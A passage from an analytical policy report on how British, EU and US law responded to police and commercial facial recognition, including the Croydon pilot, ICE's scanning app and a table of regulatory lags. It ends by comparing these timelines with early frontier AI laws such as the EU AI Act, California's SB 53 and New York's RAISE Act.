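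The proportionality finding is narrow. Bridges's lawyers wanted the court to weigh the effect on everyone scanned, but the judges refused because he had challenged two particular deployments. They accepted that it might be right to count everyone in a challenge to a general policy or statute. A challenge to a new Act of Parliament may therefore again raise the question of how to add up half a million very small intrusions.

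### From trials to routine use

The Met began operational use of live facial recognition in 2020. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged its September 2024 policy in court. The software had mistaken Thompson for his brother, who was on a watchlist. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* reports that officers stopped him in central London and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints.

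The two claimants argued that officers still had too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. The High Court rejected their claim on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge was narrow and left significant questions open. The judges considered whether the policy was clear and foreseeable, but a clear policy can still permit too much. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

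Police use had meanwhile grown a great deal. SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, about three for every 10,000 faces. The arrest rate was lower in Westminster, with 147 arrests from more than a million faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Watchlists have grown too. South Wales Police generally used lists of 400 to 800 people, while Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows lists of about 9,000 in the city centre.

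The Manchester register is also good evidence that the software has improved. In five city-centre deployments between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, the cameras scanned about 114,000 faces and the system gave 55 alerts. Officers confirmed 52 as correct, could not confirm three, and recorded none as false. A false match rate of one in a million comparisons would have produced about 1,000 false alerts with watchlists of the size used. The deployments led to 14 arrests.

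False alerts are now rare in London as well, but they disproportionately affect Black people. The Met counted ten among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and eight of the ten involved Black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force's reply that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but eight or more out of ten would occur by chance more than one time in 20 only if about half or more of the people at risk of a false alert were Black. Black people made up 13.5 percent of London's population in the 2021 census. The crowds at the places the Met chose may differ from London as a whole, and Black people may be overrepresented on the watchlists, which would raise their share of false matches. Either could explain the imbalance without bias in the software, but Black people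 would still have received most of the false alerts.

### The Croydon figures

The government's main evidence comes from a pilot in Croydon, south London, that ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Instead of using vans, the Met fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations, 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent.

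The arrests are the stronger part of the evidence, and they leave little doubt that the cameras find wanted people. Each followed a particular alert, and some of the people had escaped the police for a long time, including a woman at large for more than 20 years after an assault case in 2004. The police might have found others without the cameras, and an arrest is not a conviction.

The fall in crime is much weaker evidence, because the Met compared one area with itself a year earlier. If crime was falling across London, it would have fallen in Croydon without the cameras too, and the Met says murders fell across the city. The Met also chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and places picked after a bad period tend to improve on their own (regression to the mean).

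Specialist officers and neighbourhood police attended every operation, and extra police may reduce crime with or without cameras. Police had also used face recognition vans in the year before the pilot, which could make the cameras' effect look smaller than it was.

The cameras' limited hours are also a problem for the claim. At one arrest every 35 minutes, they ran for about 101 hours, or roughly 2 percent of the six months. They could have reduced crime the rest of the time only by taking active offenders off the street or by deterring people who did not know when the system was on. Both are possible. The Met says 61 percent of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon, so about 105 of the arrests were for local crimes, some of them old.

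The Met could run a fair test without much difficulty. It could list similar hotspots, choose at random which get cameras, and send the same number of officers to all of them. It could also count crime in neighbouring streets, in case offenders had moved. Until somebody does this, the 10.5 percent is best read as a fall that happened during the pilot, not necessarily one that the cameras caused.

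### The consultation and the promised law

In July 2025, 59 months after the Bridges ruling, Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, announced that the government would legislate on police facial recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. A ten-week consultation opened on 4 December 2025, and the Home Office said the aim was a framework allowing use "at significantly greater scale". The government was therefore asking the public how to expand the practice safely. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included the framework in the Police Reform Bill. The same day, Police Professional reported the Metropolitan Police's claim that crime had fallen during its live facial recognition pilot in Croydon (*MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot*, 2026).

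In its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), the Home Office promised a government response within 12 weeks. The response took almost 38 weeks, and ministers had already committed to a bill by the time they published it. The consultation received 1,261 responses online and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and the Home Office did not treat them as representative of the public.

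The response finally came on 4 November 2026, with an announcement in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

| Subject | Law in force in early December 2026 | Promised on 4 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to use it | Common law, data protection law and each force's published policy | A specific statute |
| Where police may use it | Criteria in each force's policy | Only where officers believe wanted people could be present |
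| Bias | A general duty to make reasonable enquiries | Rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race |
| Oversight | A commissioner for surveillance cameras without enforcement powers; the Information Commissioner for data protection | One independent watchdog, able to seek a court injunction in extreme cases |
| Shops and other businesses | Data protection law | A separate legal code |

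Nothing in the right-hand column is law. On 17 November William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who advises the government on the subject, was still waiting for the bill to go before Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards would be in the Act itself and which in a code of practice, how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had also seen police forces use the technology in different ways.

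Much of the promised law restates what the courts had already required. The duty to look for bias comes from Bridges. The rule on location is, if anything, looser than the court's example of a suitable criterion, which was reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist "will be present". Officers with a list of 9,000 names could say that a wanted person might be on almost any busy shopping street.

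The watchdog is the most substantive addition. The present commissioner can only encourage forces to follow a code, and breaking the code does not by itself make a force liable. The watchdog could ask a court for an injunction, which would bind a force if a judge granted it.

Independent testing could also be important. In December 2025 the Home Office released tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the program that police then used for retrospective searches of their national database. At one setting, it wrongly returned a candidate in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. Police had been searching that database by face since 2014. The Home Office now says that a new program, which forces can adopt from 2027, is accurate and free of bias.

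The government and police have expanded facial recognition without waiting for the bill. The November announcement followed an £11 million investment to triple the number of live facial recognition vans in England and Wales. The Met planned to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by December (Metropolitan Police, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). In October, McConvey (2026) reported in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that immigration enforcement had written its own rules. On 20 November, 16 days after the Home Office promised new safeguards, Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to a trial in which 100 Met officers carry handheld devices that scan people's faces without consent.

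### The objections in Britain

Campaigners had asked for a law for years, so they find it hard to oppose one. Liberty welcomed the commitment but said the safeguards should have been in place before the cameras reached town centres. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch asks the government to halt the rollout in the meantime and warns against copying the EU's rules, whose safeguards it considers vague and easy to get around.

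The most important disagreement is about how serious a case must be to justify police use. Big Brother Watch's *Civil Liberties Risks to Watch For in the King's Speech* (2026) calls for a law that limits police use to the most serious cases. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, agrees that there should be some limit, and said, for example, that she would not expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine. But the November announcement does not list the offences that would justify a scan. The Croydon arrests included 37 for breaching conditions set by a court and one of a man wanted for voyeurism, neither of which is on the EU's list for live use. A British law as strict as the EU's would have prevented some of the arrests that the government cites in support of the technology.

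Police can argue that the intrusion is slight and that most people support the cameras. A single scan probably does little harm to a passer-by whose data is deleted at once. But this argument is a weaker answer to the concern that use of the cameras will grow. Someone who lives near permanent cameras could be scanned every day, and Parliament will be setting rules for that situation.

### Federal agencies in the United States

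American federal agencies adopted face recognition in much the same way, with even less public argument. In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 of 42 federal agencies employing law enforcement officers owned or used it. Fourteen agencies used systems belonging to someone else, such as a state or a company, and 13 of those agencies did not track which ones their staff used.

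Immigration officers have since begun using the technology on the street. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches government records for a name and immigration status. According to internal documents the site later published, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told him that an officer could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate.

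That would be a serious mistake with a gallery this large, which 404 Media put at 200 million images. At the false match rate used earlier, 1 in 500 million, about a third of searches would match at least one stranger. That rate came from mug shots taken in good conditions. The Department of Homeland Security says it sets a high threshold, which would lower the share of searches that match a stranger. In one Oregon case, the app gave two different names for the same woman.

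ICE also buys searches from Clearview. A $3.75 million contract from September 2025 covered cases of child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers. Customs and Border Protection agreed in early 2026 to pay $225,000 for a year's access. Clearview's 2022 settlement in Illinois did not restrict sales to federal agencies.

No federal statute specifically authorises street scans with Mobile Fortify. Immigration law lets officers question anyone they believe to be a foreigner, without a warrant, about their right to be in the country, and the department presents the app as a way to verify identity and status during such operations. This argument resembles the British police's reliance on the common law. It has some merit, since an officer who may ask for a name may presumably check the answer. But a person can refuse a question or answer it with a document, whereas a scan is done without the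 person's agreement and creates a record that is kept for 15 years.

Illinois and Chicago sued the department over the practice in January 2026. They said that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times and argued that Congress had never authorised them to collect biometric data in this way. The claim resembles the first ground in Bridges, where the English court asked for a clearer policy, which the police could write themselves. But if an American court agreed that the department lacked this power, the department would need Congress to grant it.

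### The moratorium bill

For more than six years, Congress has had a bill that would stop most of this. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 June 2020, the day after Boston's council voted for its ban. The bill would have barred federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress passed a law allowing it, and withheld certain police grants from states and cities that did not adopt a similar moratorium. It would also have let people sue over violations and barred the use of face recognition results as evidence in court.

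The sponsors tried again in 2021 and 2023. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reported on 28 September that the latest version is broader and would require Congress to explicitly authorise federal biometric systems.

Several things have held the bill back. Its sponsors have been almost entirely Democrats, although a 2019 House committee hearing showed concern in both parties. The bill is so broad that it gives airports, border officers, the FBI and local police a common reason to oppose it. Critics of face recognition are also divided, because some members of Congress who want limits prefer a warrant rule, as in a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2022.

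A narrower bill also stalled, which suggests that breadth is only part of the explanation. Senators from both parties proposed limits on face scans at airport security, where passengers had already become used to them. In July 2025 the Senate commerce committee dropped a planned vote on the bill after airlines and travel companies objected, another case in which the technology had gained supporters before it had rules.

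Agencies such as ICE can keep using facial recognition unless their opponents get a law passed or win in court, whereas police in the EU cannot use live identification until a law allows it. Bills that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the moratorium had a little over three months to pass when its sponsors revived it in September.

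## What set the timing of each response

Aaron Peskin introduced San Francisco's ban on 29 January 2019 (Tenth Amendment Center, 2019), and the city's supervisors voted for it 15 weeks later, in May. Sponsors in Congress have introduced a moratorium four times since June 2020, but Congress hasn't passed it. The software was much the same in both places, so the pace of the technology can't explain the difference.

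### The intervals

The table compares the timing of the main responses. The numbers in brackets are months from exposure, and a minus sign marks an event before exposure. "First visible effect" means the first penalty, binding settlement, adverse court ruling or documented change of plan.

| Response | Demonstration | Release | Exposure | Adoption | Application | First visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
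| Illinois law, against Facebook's tagging | None | Jun 2011 (0) | Jun 2011 | Oct 2008 (−32) | Oct 2008 (−32) | Feb 2021 (116) |
| Texas law, against Facebook's tagging | None | Jun 2011 (0) | Jun 2011 | By 2009 | 2009 (−29 to −18) | Jul 2024 (157) |
| Illinois law, against Clearview | Aug 2011 (−101) | Feb 2019 (−11) | Jan 2020 | Oct 2008 (−135) | Oct 2008 (−135) | May 2022 (28) |
| GDPR, against Clearview | Aug 2011 (−101) | Feb 2019 (−11) | Jan 2020 | Apr 2016 (−45) | May 2018 (−20) | Feb 2021 (13) |
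| San Francisco's ban | Aug 2011 (−101) | Feb 2019 (−11) | Jan 2020 | May 2019 (−8) | Jul 2019 (−7) | Unclear |
| Sales pauses by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | Aug 2011 (−101) | Feb 2019 (−11) | Jan 2020 | Jun 2020 (5) | Jun 2020 (5) | Jun 2020 (5) |
| Moratorium bill in Congress | Aug 2011 (−101) | Feb 2019 (−11) | Jan 2020 | Not adopted after 83 | None | None |
| EU ban on untargeted scraping | Aug 2011 (−101) | Feb 2019 (−11) | Jan 2020 | Jun 2024 (53) | Feb 2025 (60) | None known |
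| EU permission rule for retrospective searches | Aug 2011 (−101) | Feb 2019 (−11) | Jan 2020 | Jun 2024 (53) | Dec 2027 (94) | Not yet possible |
| EU ban on live police identification | None clear | May 2017 (0) | May 2017 | Jun 2024 (85) | Feb 2025 (93) | Aug 2026 (111) |
| British ruling in Bridges | None clear | May 2017 (0) | May 2017 | Older law | Older law | Aug 2020 (39) |
| British statute on police use | None clear | May 2017 (0) | May 2017 | Promised Nov 2026 (114) | None | None |
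| EU ban on sexual image generators | None | Jun 2019 (−78) | Turn of 2026 | Jul 2026 (6) | Dec 2026 (11) | Too early |
| Meta's removal of code for its glasses | None | Not released | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 (0) | Jun 2026 (0) | Jun 2026 (0) |

Intervals are rounded to the nearest month, as in the case of the scraping ban. The New York Times exposed Clearview on 18 January 2020, and the EU institutions signed the AI Act 52 months and 26 days later, on 13 June 2024. The 26 days are 0.84 of a 31-day month, so the interval rounds to 53 months. The ban began to apply on 2 February 2025, 60 months and 15 days after the exposure, which rounds to 60. Subtracting the rounded figures gives seven months between adoption and application, but a direct count gives 7.65, which rounds to eight. Differences between cells can therefore be out by a month. Where the sources give only a month, the count runs between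 calendar months.

Several dates are judgements. Clearview's release date is when it gained its first paying police customer, although private individuals had the app earlier. Live scanning has no clear demonstration date because the 2001 Super Bowl scan was public but did not show that the method worked. The three rows on live use start in May 2017, when South Wales Police began regular use, although other British forces had run trials earlier. The same start date applies to the EU's ban because Wales was then in the EU.

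The San Francisco Administrative Code records that San Francisco's facial recognition ban was approved on 31 May 2019 and took effect on 1 July. Its effect is harder to date because the police had stopped testing the technology in 2017. They have since admitted breaching the ban six times, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

The last column is the least strictly defined. For the GDPR, it gives the month in which Sweden's regulator fined the police for using Clearview. If the measure were proof that the company had no European customers, the date would be October 2023, a lag of 45 months. There is still no proof of deletion. The table omits Rite Aid because its case has no clear exposure date, but the Federal Trade Commission's order came 134 months after the chain began scanning shoppers.

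### Knowledge, victims and scandal

Congress did not legislate after any of four warnings about facial recognition between 2012 and 2016, which suggests that ignorance did not cause its delay. Senators heard Acquisti's warning in July 2012, and the Federal Trade Commission published its consent rule that October. Fortune (2019) describes two more warnings from 2016. A Georgetown Law study found that police could search the faces of one in two Americans, and a Government Accountability Office report criticised the FBI for not disclosing how much it used the technology.

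Ignorance explains the 11 months in which Clearview sold searches unnoticed, and the nine or ten months that typically pass before the public hears of a wrongful arrest. But both delays are short compared with the 83 months since Clearview was exposed.

A second explanation is that nobody could point to a victim. If so, there should be no rule before the first named victim and one fairly soon afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission fits best, because the ban on unfair practices that it enforces covers only those that injure people or are likely to. The EU's ban on sexual image generators also fits. San Francisco doesn't, since its supervisors voted before the public knew of any wrongful arrest from a false match, and the city's best-known victim of surveillance, Denise Green, had been harmed by a licence plate reader. Nor does Springfield, Massachusetts, where councillors moved to block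 face recognition when the police said they had no plans to use it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some cities and states ban facial recognition technology*.

Wrongful arrests have not been enough to get Congress to pass a moratorium on facial recognition. Robert Williams's arrest reached the national press in June 2020, the month the moratorium bill was first introduced, and by June 2026 the ACLU had counted 15 such cases.

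Scandal better explains the quick responses. Meta removed its code the day after WIRED's report, and the three sales pauses came within 17 days of George Floyd's murder. In Minneapolis, where Floyd died, the council voted unanimously for a ban the following February. A campaigner there told Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Racist* that the case would have been harder to make if police had not killed him. But seven of the first eight city bans came before Clearview's exposure, and San Francisco's came a year before Floyd's death. Scandal also doesn't explain why some responses to scandals took much longer than others. The EU took six months to ban sexual image generators and 53 months to ban scraping.

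### Older laws and the number of bodies that had to agree

An enforcer with a law already in force should act sooner than a legislature that has to write one, and this is the best supported of the seven explanations for the timing of first steps. Vermont sued Clearview 52 days after the exposure, and the ACLU sued under the Illinois law after four months. The eight data protection decisions against Clearview came 12 to 52 months after the exposure, with a median of 29, and all eight came before the EU signed a new rule on scraping.

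An existing law saves time only if someone notices a breach and has both the power and the will to act on it. In Texas, no attorney general used the state's biometric law for about 13 years, and in Illinois the law went almost unused for seven.

An old law does not guarantee an effect either, as the uncollected fines against Clearview show. The enforcer's ability to compel the defendant explains much of the table's last column, though it is not on the list of rival explanations.

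If response time depends on how many bodies must agree, cities should be fastest and the EU slowest. San Francisco's 15 weeks and the AI Act's 38 months fit that pattern well. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer who worked on the San Francisco text, argues in SouthGATV's *Beyond San Francisco, more cities are saying no to facial recognition* that local governments can often act more quickly. His colleague Kade Crockford says in Techdirt's *Somerville, Massachusetts Becomes The Second US City To Ban Facial Recognition Tech* (2019) that states have the capacity to regulate and towns mostly don't, so the ACLU asked states for a pause and towns for a ban. On this view, cities were quick partly because they chose a ban, the simplest kind of rule, which needs no inspectors or licensing scheme.

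In several cases, the number of bodies that had to agree does not explain how long a response took. Illinois has two legislative chambers and a governor, and it passed its biometric law unanimously in under eight months. The same EU institutions took 38 months to adopt the AI Act and less than eight to amend it. A British government with a majority needs fewer agreements than the EU does, yet it did not promise a statute until 114 months after the South Wales deployments began.

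Small size doesn't guarantee speed either. Fidler and Liu (2020), in *Four Obstacles to Local Surveillance Ordinances*, studied five American cities where general laws on police surveillance had stalled. In three of them, a mayor with a veto objected. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the mayor vetoed a camera ordinance in 2017, supposedly because it wasn't comprehensive enough, yet the city had adopted a face recognition ban by February 2020. The number of bodies involved was the same, but the subject had changed from cameras to face recognition. Fidler and Liu found that sponsors did badly in debates about cameras, which many residents wanted.

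### The police and technical standards

If the police decide the timing, rules should come quickly where no police force relies on the technology, and late or with exceptions where one does. The EU's bans fit the second case. Their police exceptions are widest for live identification, which interior ministries wanted, and the EU regulated searches from a still image most lightly of all.

Police opposition alone did not stop the California bans. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law* describes a form letter that the police officers' union gave its supporters to send to the city's supervisors. The supervisors still passed the ban by 8 votes to 1. The Daily Beast's *Facial Recognition Bans* reports that Oakland's police asked for searches of recorded footage to remain legal, and the council unanimously refused. But neither force was using face recognition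 at the time. Brian Hofer, the Oakland campaigner, expected more resistance from two county sheriffs who were using it.

A police force that can credit facial recognition with many arrests can withstand a well-known failure. New York's police had used the technology for eight years by 2019, and their commissioner credited it with 998 arrests in 2018. They were still using it in December 2024, when it failed to identify the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson. According to Hu's *Facial Recognition AI* (2025), a customer at a McDonald's recognised the suspect instead.

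Fidler and Liu's five stalled cities fit the same pattern, since police in four of them objected from the start. Miami Beach police sent the council a memorandum on 26 July 2017, and the ordinance never returned to the agenda. These laws covered equipment that police already had, which may be why the objections carried more weight than in San Francisco. Fidler and Liu did not check how often police also objected in the 14 places that passed such laws, so their evidence can't show that the objections caused the laws to stall.

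Dependence on the technology therefore predicts the timing of a response better than opposition to the rule does. Dependence also grows with time, much as Collingridge's dilemma of control suggests. It does not explain every delay, though, because the scraping ban had almost no opponents and still took 53 months.

Missing technical standards can delay only the rules that depend on them. This explanation fits the AI Act's duties on makers of high-risk systems, which the EU postponed by 16 months while the Act's bans took effect on time. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) traces the Act's reliance on standards to its origins as a product safety law, to which the Parliament later added fundamental rights. A product safety law sets goals for makers and leaves the details to standards bodies, so a late standard holds up the duty. But the EU also postponed the permission rule for retrospective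 searches, which requires a judge's approval and doesn't depend on a standard. Missing standards also don't explain when rules were adopted, and no American rule in the table depended on one.

### Ready texts and policy windows

The EU's two product bans are the closest the table comes to a controlled comparison. The same institutions passed both, each followed a public scandal, and hardly anyone defended either product. The delay between scandal and ban was 47 months shorter for sexual image generators than for scraping, where the scandal was Clearview's exposure.

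The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for such differences in 1984. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe its three separate streams: attention to a problem, worked-out proposals, and politicians with the motive and opportunity to adopt one. Major change needs all three at once, in a brief "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention moves quickly between problems, but a workable proposal takes years of revision, so people who want a change draft it in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

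San Francisco's ban was five sentences inside a 12-page law on surveillance equipment, the Daily Beast reports. The ACLU had helped to write the larger law, and San Francisco was the tenth jurisdiction to adopt a version of it, according to Media Alliance's *San Francisco Approves Oversight of Surveillance Tech* (2019). Peskin's staff therefore did not have to invent definitions, reporting duties or a way to enforce the rule. Hofer then copied the five sentences into Oakland's existing law, and councillors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ithaca, New York, phoned Oakland to ask for the text. ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition (or Other Surveillance Technology)* later provided a version with blanks for the city's name, so any council with the interest and the votes could pass a ban without drafting its own.

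When a policy window opened in Brussels in January 2020, there was no bill yet. By the time of the Grok scandal, an amendment was already in negotiation, and the Parliament and the Council only had to add to it. Cairney and Zahariadis describe the same practice in Congress, where members attach favoured proposals to other bills in progress.

A draft also limits what later negotiations can change. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) lists three exceptions to the live identification ban in the Commission's first version, so campaigners for a complete ban were arguing against a text that already allowed police to scan crowds in some cases. All three exceptions are in the final Act, although negotiators narrowed the one for suspects.

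Kingdon's account explains failures almost too easily, because someone could say a stream was missing from any proposal that failed. The Federal Trade Commission had a proposal in 2012 but little public attention, and the moratorium bill of June 2020 had a great deal of attention but not enough votes. Cairney and Zahariadis also ask whether the metaphor can be made precise enough to identify causes. The EU comparison is better evidence because the clearest difference between the two cases was whether there was a bill, although the victims were also much easier to see in 2026.

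### Objections to the idea of lag

In six of the 14 rows, the rule existed before the exposure. This supports the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses's doubt that most new technology leaves the law behind. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses (2003) points out that all conduct is already subject to law, and that killing someone with a newly invented device is still murder. Where the law is unclear, a court cannot refuse to decide, so judges adapt the rules case by case without waiting for a legislature.

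Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the picture of a race, which treats law and technology as two things that can each be ahead or behind. She separates four problems that the picture runs together, and face recognition has produced all of them:

- People may want a special law for the new conduct, as with the EU's ban on live identification.
- It may be uncertain how an old rule applies. Illinois judges had to decide whether a template made from a photograph counts as a photograph.
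- An old rule may cover too much or too little. Vermont's consumer law covered Clearview's conduct, on the state's account, but the state's courts had no authority over the company.
- The reason behind an old rule may have gone. American courts held that people have no privacy in the features they show in public, at a time when few observers could put a name to a stranger's face.

Her criticism is right about the phrase "the law is lagging", which doesn't specify which of these problems is meant or when the lag began. It applies less to an interval between two named events. The cases also show the limit of relying on courts. A judge must decide a case only if the defendant is properly before the court. A Vermont judge found that Clearview was not, and the Seventh Circuit left the company's business as a whole to the political branches.

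*European Biometric Surveillance, Concrete Rules, and Uniform Enforcement* (2024) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that European law is too general and that regulators failed to step in before harm occurred. It praises the precise American bans, but the record supports precision less clearly. Regulators have fined Clearview and issued orders against it under the general GDPR, while there is no known case under the precise scraping ban.

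Another objection is that the idea of lag assumes more law is needed. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that early legislation has hidden harms, including biased enforcement and capture by industry, and that the law "must not chase" technology. A Lawfare commentary on AI companions holds that policymakers are more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) adds that the idea of lag treats technology as an outside force acting on society.

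People's decisions shaped how face recognition developed and spread. The American government chose to pay for much of the early research, Google chose not to release its search tool, and police forces chose to buy Clearview's. Intervals were often long because somebody preferred the existing rules and decided to keep them. The table therefore does not show that a shorter interval would have been better, and the figure of 53 is not evidence for or against the EU's ban on scraping.

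Waiting sometimes improved the evidence. NIST published its study of false matches across demographic groups seven months after San Francisco's vote, and facial recognition programs have become much more accurate since. A minimum accuracy set by statute in 2001 would have been obsolete within a few years. But delay helps only if someone uses the time to take measurements, and neither the British police nor the American cities with bans appear to have done so properly.

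San Francisco also provides the best example of an early rule that was too broad. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) defined face recognition as any process that helps to identify or verify a person by their face, and made it unlawful for a department even to possess it. That wording covered phones that unlock by recognizing their owner's face. The board's *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) corrected this in December by allowing devices with a built-in feature that staff do not use and cannot delete. The supervisors passed it 11 to 0, seven months after the original vote. It also weakened enforcement by giving the city 30 days to correct a violation before anyone could sue.

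Other early rules also needed correction. Illinois limited damages under its biometric privacy law less than 18 months after the White Castle ruling, and California's ban on face recognition in body cameras was written to expire after three years. These examples suggest that early mistakes need not become permanent. Late rules can also be flawed. The EU had more than four years to watch Clearview and still wrote a ban that the company can probably avoid.

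Being easy to correct also makes a rule easy to abandon. In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved a measure letting police try most new surveillance equipment for a year before seeking the supervisors' approval. The code still prohibits face recognition, but Hofer told 48 Hills in 2026 that the city had "moved far away" from its 2019 position. His organisation was still suing over breaches of the ban.

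### Limits of the comparison

The table's fourteen rows are too few to separate seven explanations, and they are not independent. Seven of them share Clearview's dates, and three of the EU's rules come from one statute. The later city bans, which the table omits, were partly copies of San Francisco's.

The comparison covers one technology, which is easy to switch off and has a powerful public-sector customer. It mostly covers the United States, Britain and the EU, and leaves out China, where the state is the largest user. Standards or industry lobbying might matter more for a different technology. Lobbying played a small part here once the trade associations' talks had failed.

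The cases were also selected because something happened in them. A city council that never discussed face recognition has no date to enter, so the table probably makes governments look more active than they were. Fidler and Liu's five cities reduce this bias slightly. A proper sample would take every jurisdiction whose police used the technology in a given year and track what each one did afterward.

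All seven explanations were fitted to outcomes that were already known, which makes it easy to find a reason for each date. Britain is a fairer test because its bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November 2026. If the number of bodies sets the timing, a government with a majority should pass the bill quickly once it is introduced. If police dependence matters more, the Act should leave most present deployments lawful, including Croydon's cameras, however quickly it passes.

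## What the record predicts for frontier AI

It is easy to explain the timing of face recognition laws after the event, so this section tests the same explanations on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The table turns them into five predictions and gives a result that would count against each. Much of the evidence already existed by December 2026, so the section mainly checks whether the explanations fit what had already happened, with some forecasting.

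| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Enforcers using existing law act before new statutes do | The first suits and orders rest on laws written for frontier AI |
| Another firm releases a capability that leading firms withhold | A withheld capability stays off the market for years |
| Rules on visible uses come sooner than rules on capabilities | Duties triggered by a model's power apply first |
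| Legislators adopt duties, then defer or narrow them | Duties apply on time and become stricter |
| States exempt their own security use | A statute limits what armies or intelligence agencies do with frontier models |

### The frontier laws

The EU added duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act during the negotiations, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider must then also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office got its enforcement powers only a year later (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order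 changes and impose fines. The July 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also expanded the office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a strict frontier AI bill, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the main duties as publishing a safety framework and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk, reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. According to the law firm O’Melveny, large developers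 must also regularly report the risks of using their models internally, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Federal politicians have tried to override such laws. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 followed a failed attempt in Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have lasted ten years, and the California Attorney General had lobbied against it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order cannot repeal a state statute, and California was still adding to its rules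 in November 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, SB 53 does let a developer follow a designated federal standard on reporting incidents instead of the state's rules, if the federal standard is at least as strict.

| Law | Adopted | Applies from | Months from ChatGPT's release to adoption | To application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 18 | 32 |
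| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 34 | 37 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 37 | 49 |

All three came sooner after release than the main face recognition rules did. The same EU statute bans untargeted scraping and sets duties for general-purpose models. It was signed 64 months after Clearview's first police contract but only 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

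The starting date favours the EU, because OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, an earlier model of the same family, since June 2020. Counting from then makes the lag 48 months. Legislators were also negotiating the AI Act before ChatGPT appeared, so they had a bill to amend, as they did when they banned sexual image generators.

### Existing law moved first

Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to act against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, four months after its release and more than 14 months before the EU signed the AI Act. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about a month later with new privacy notices and an age check.

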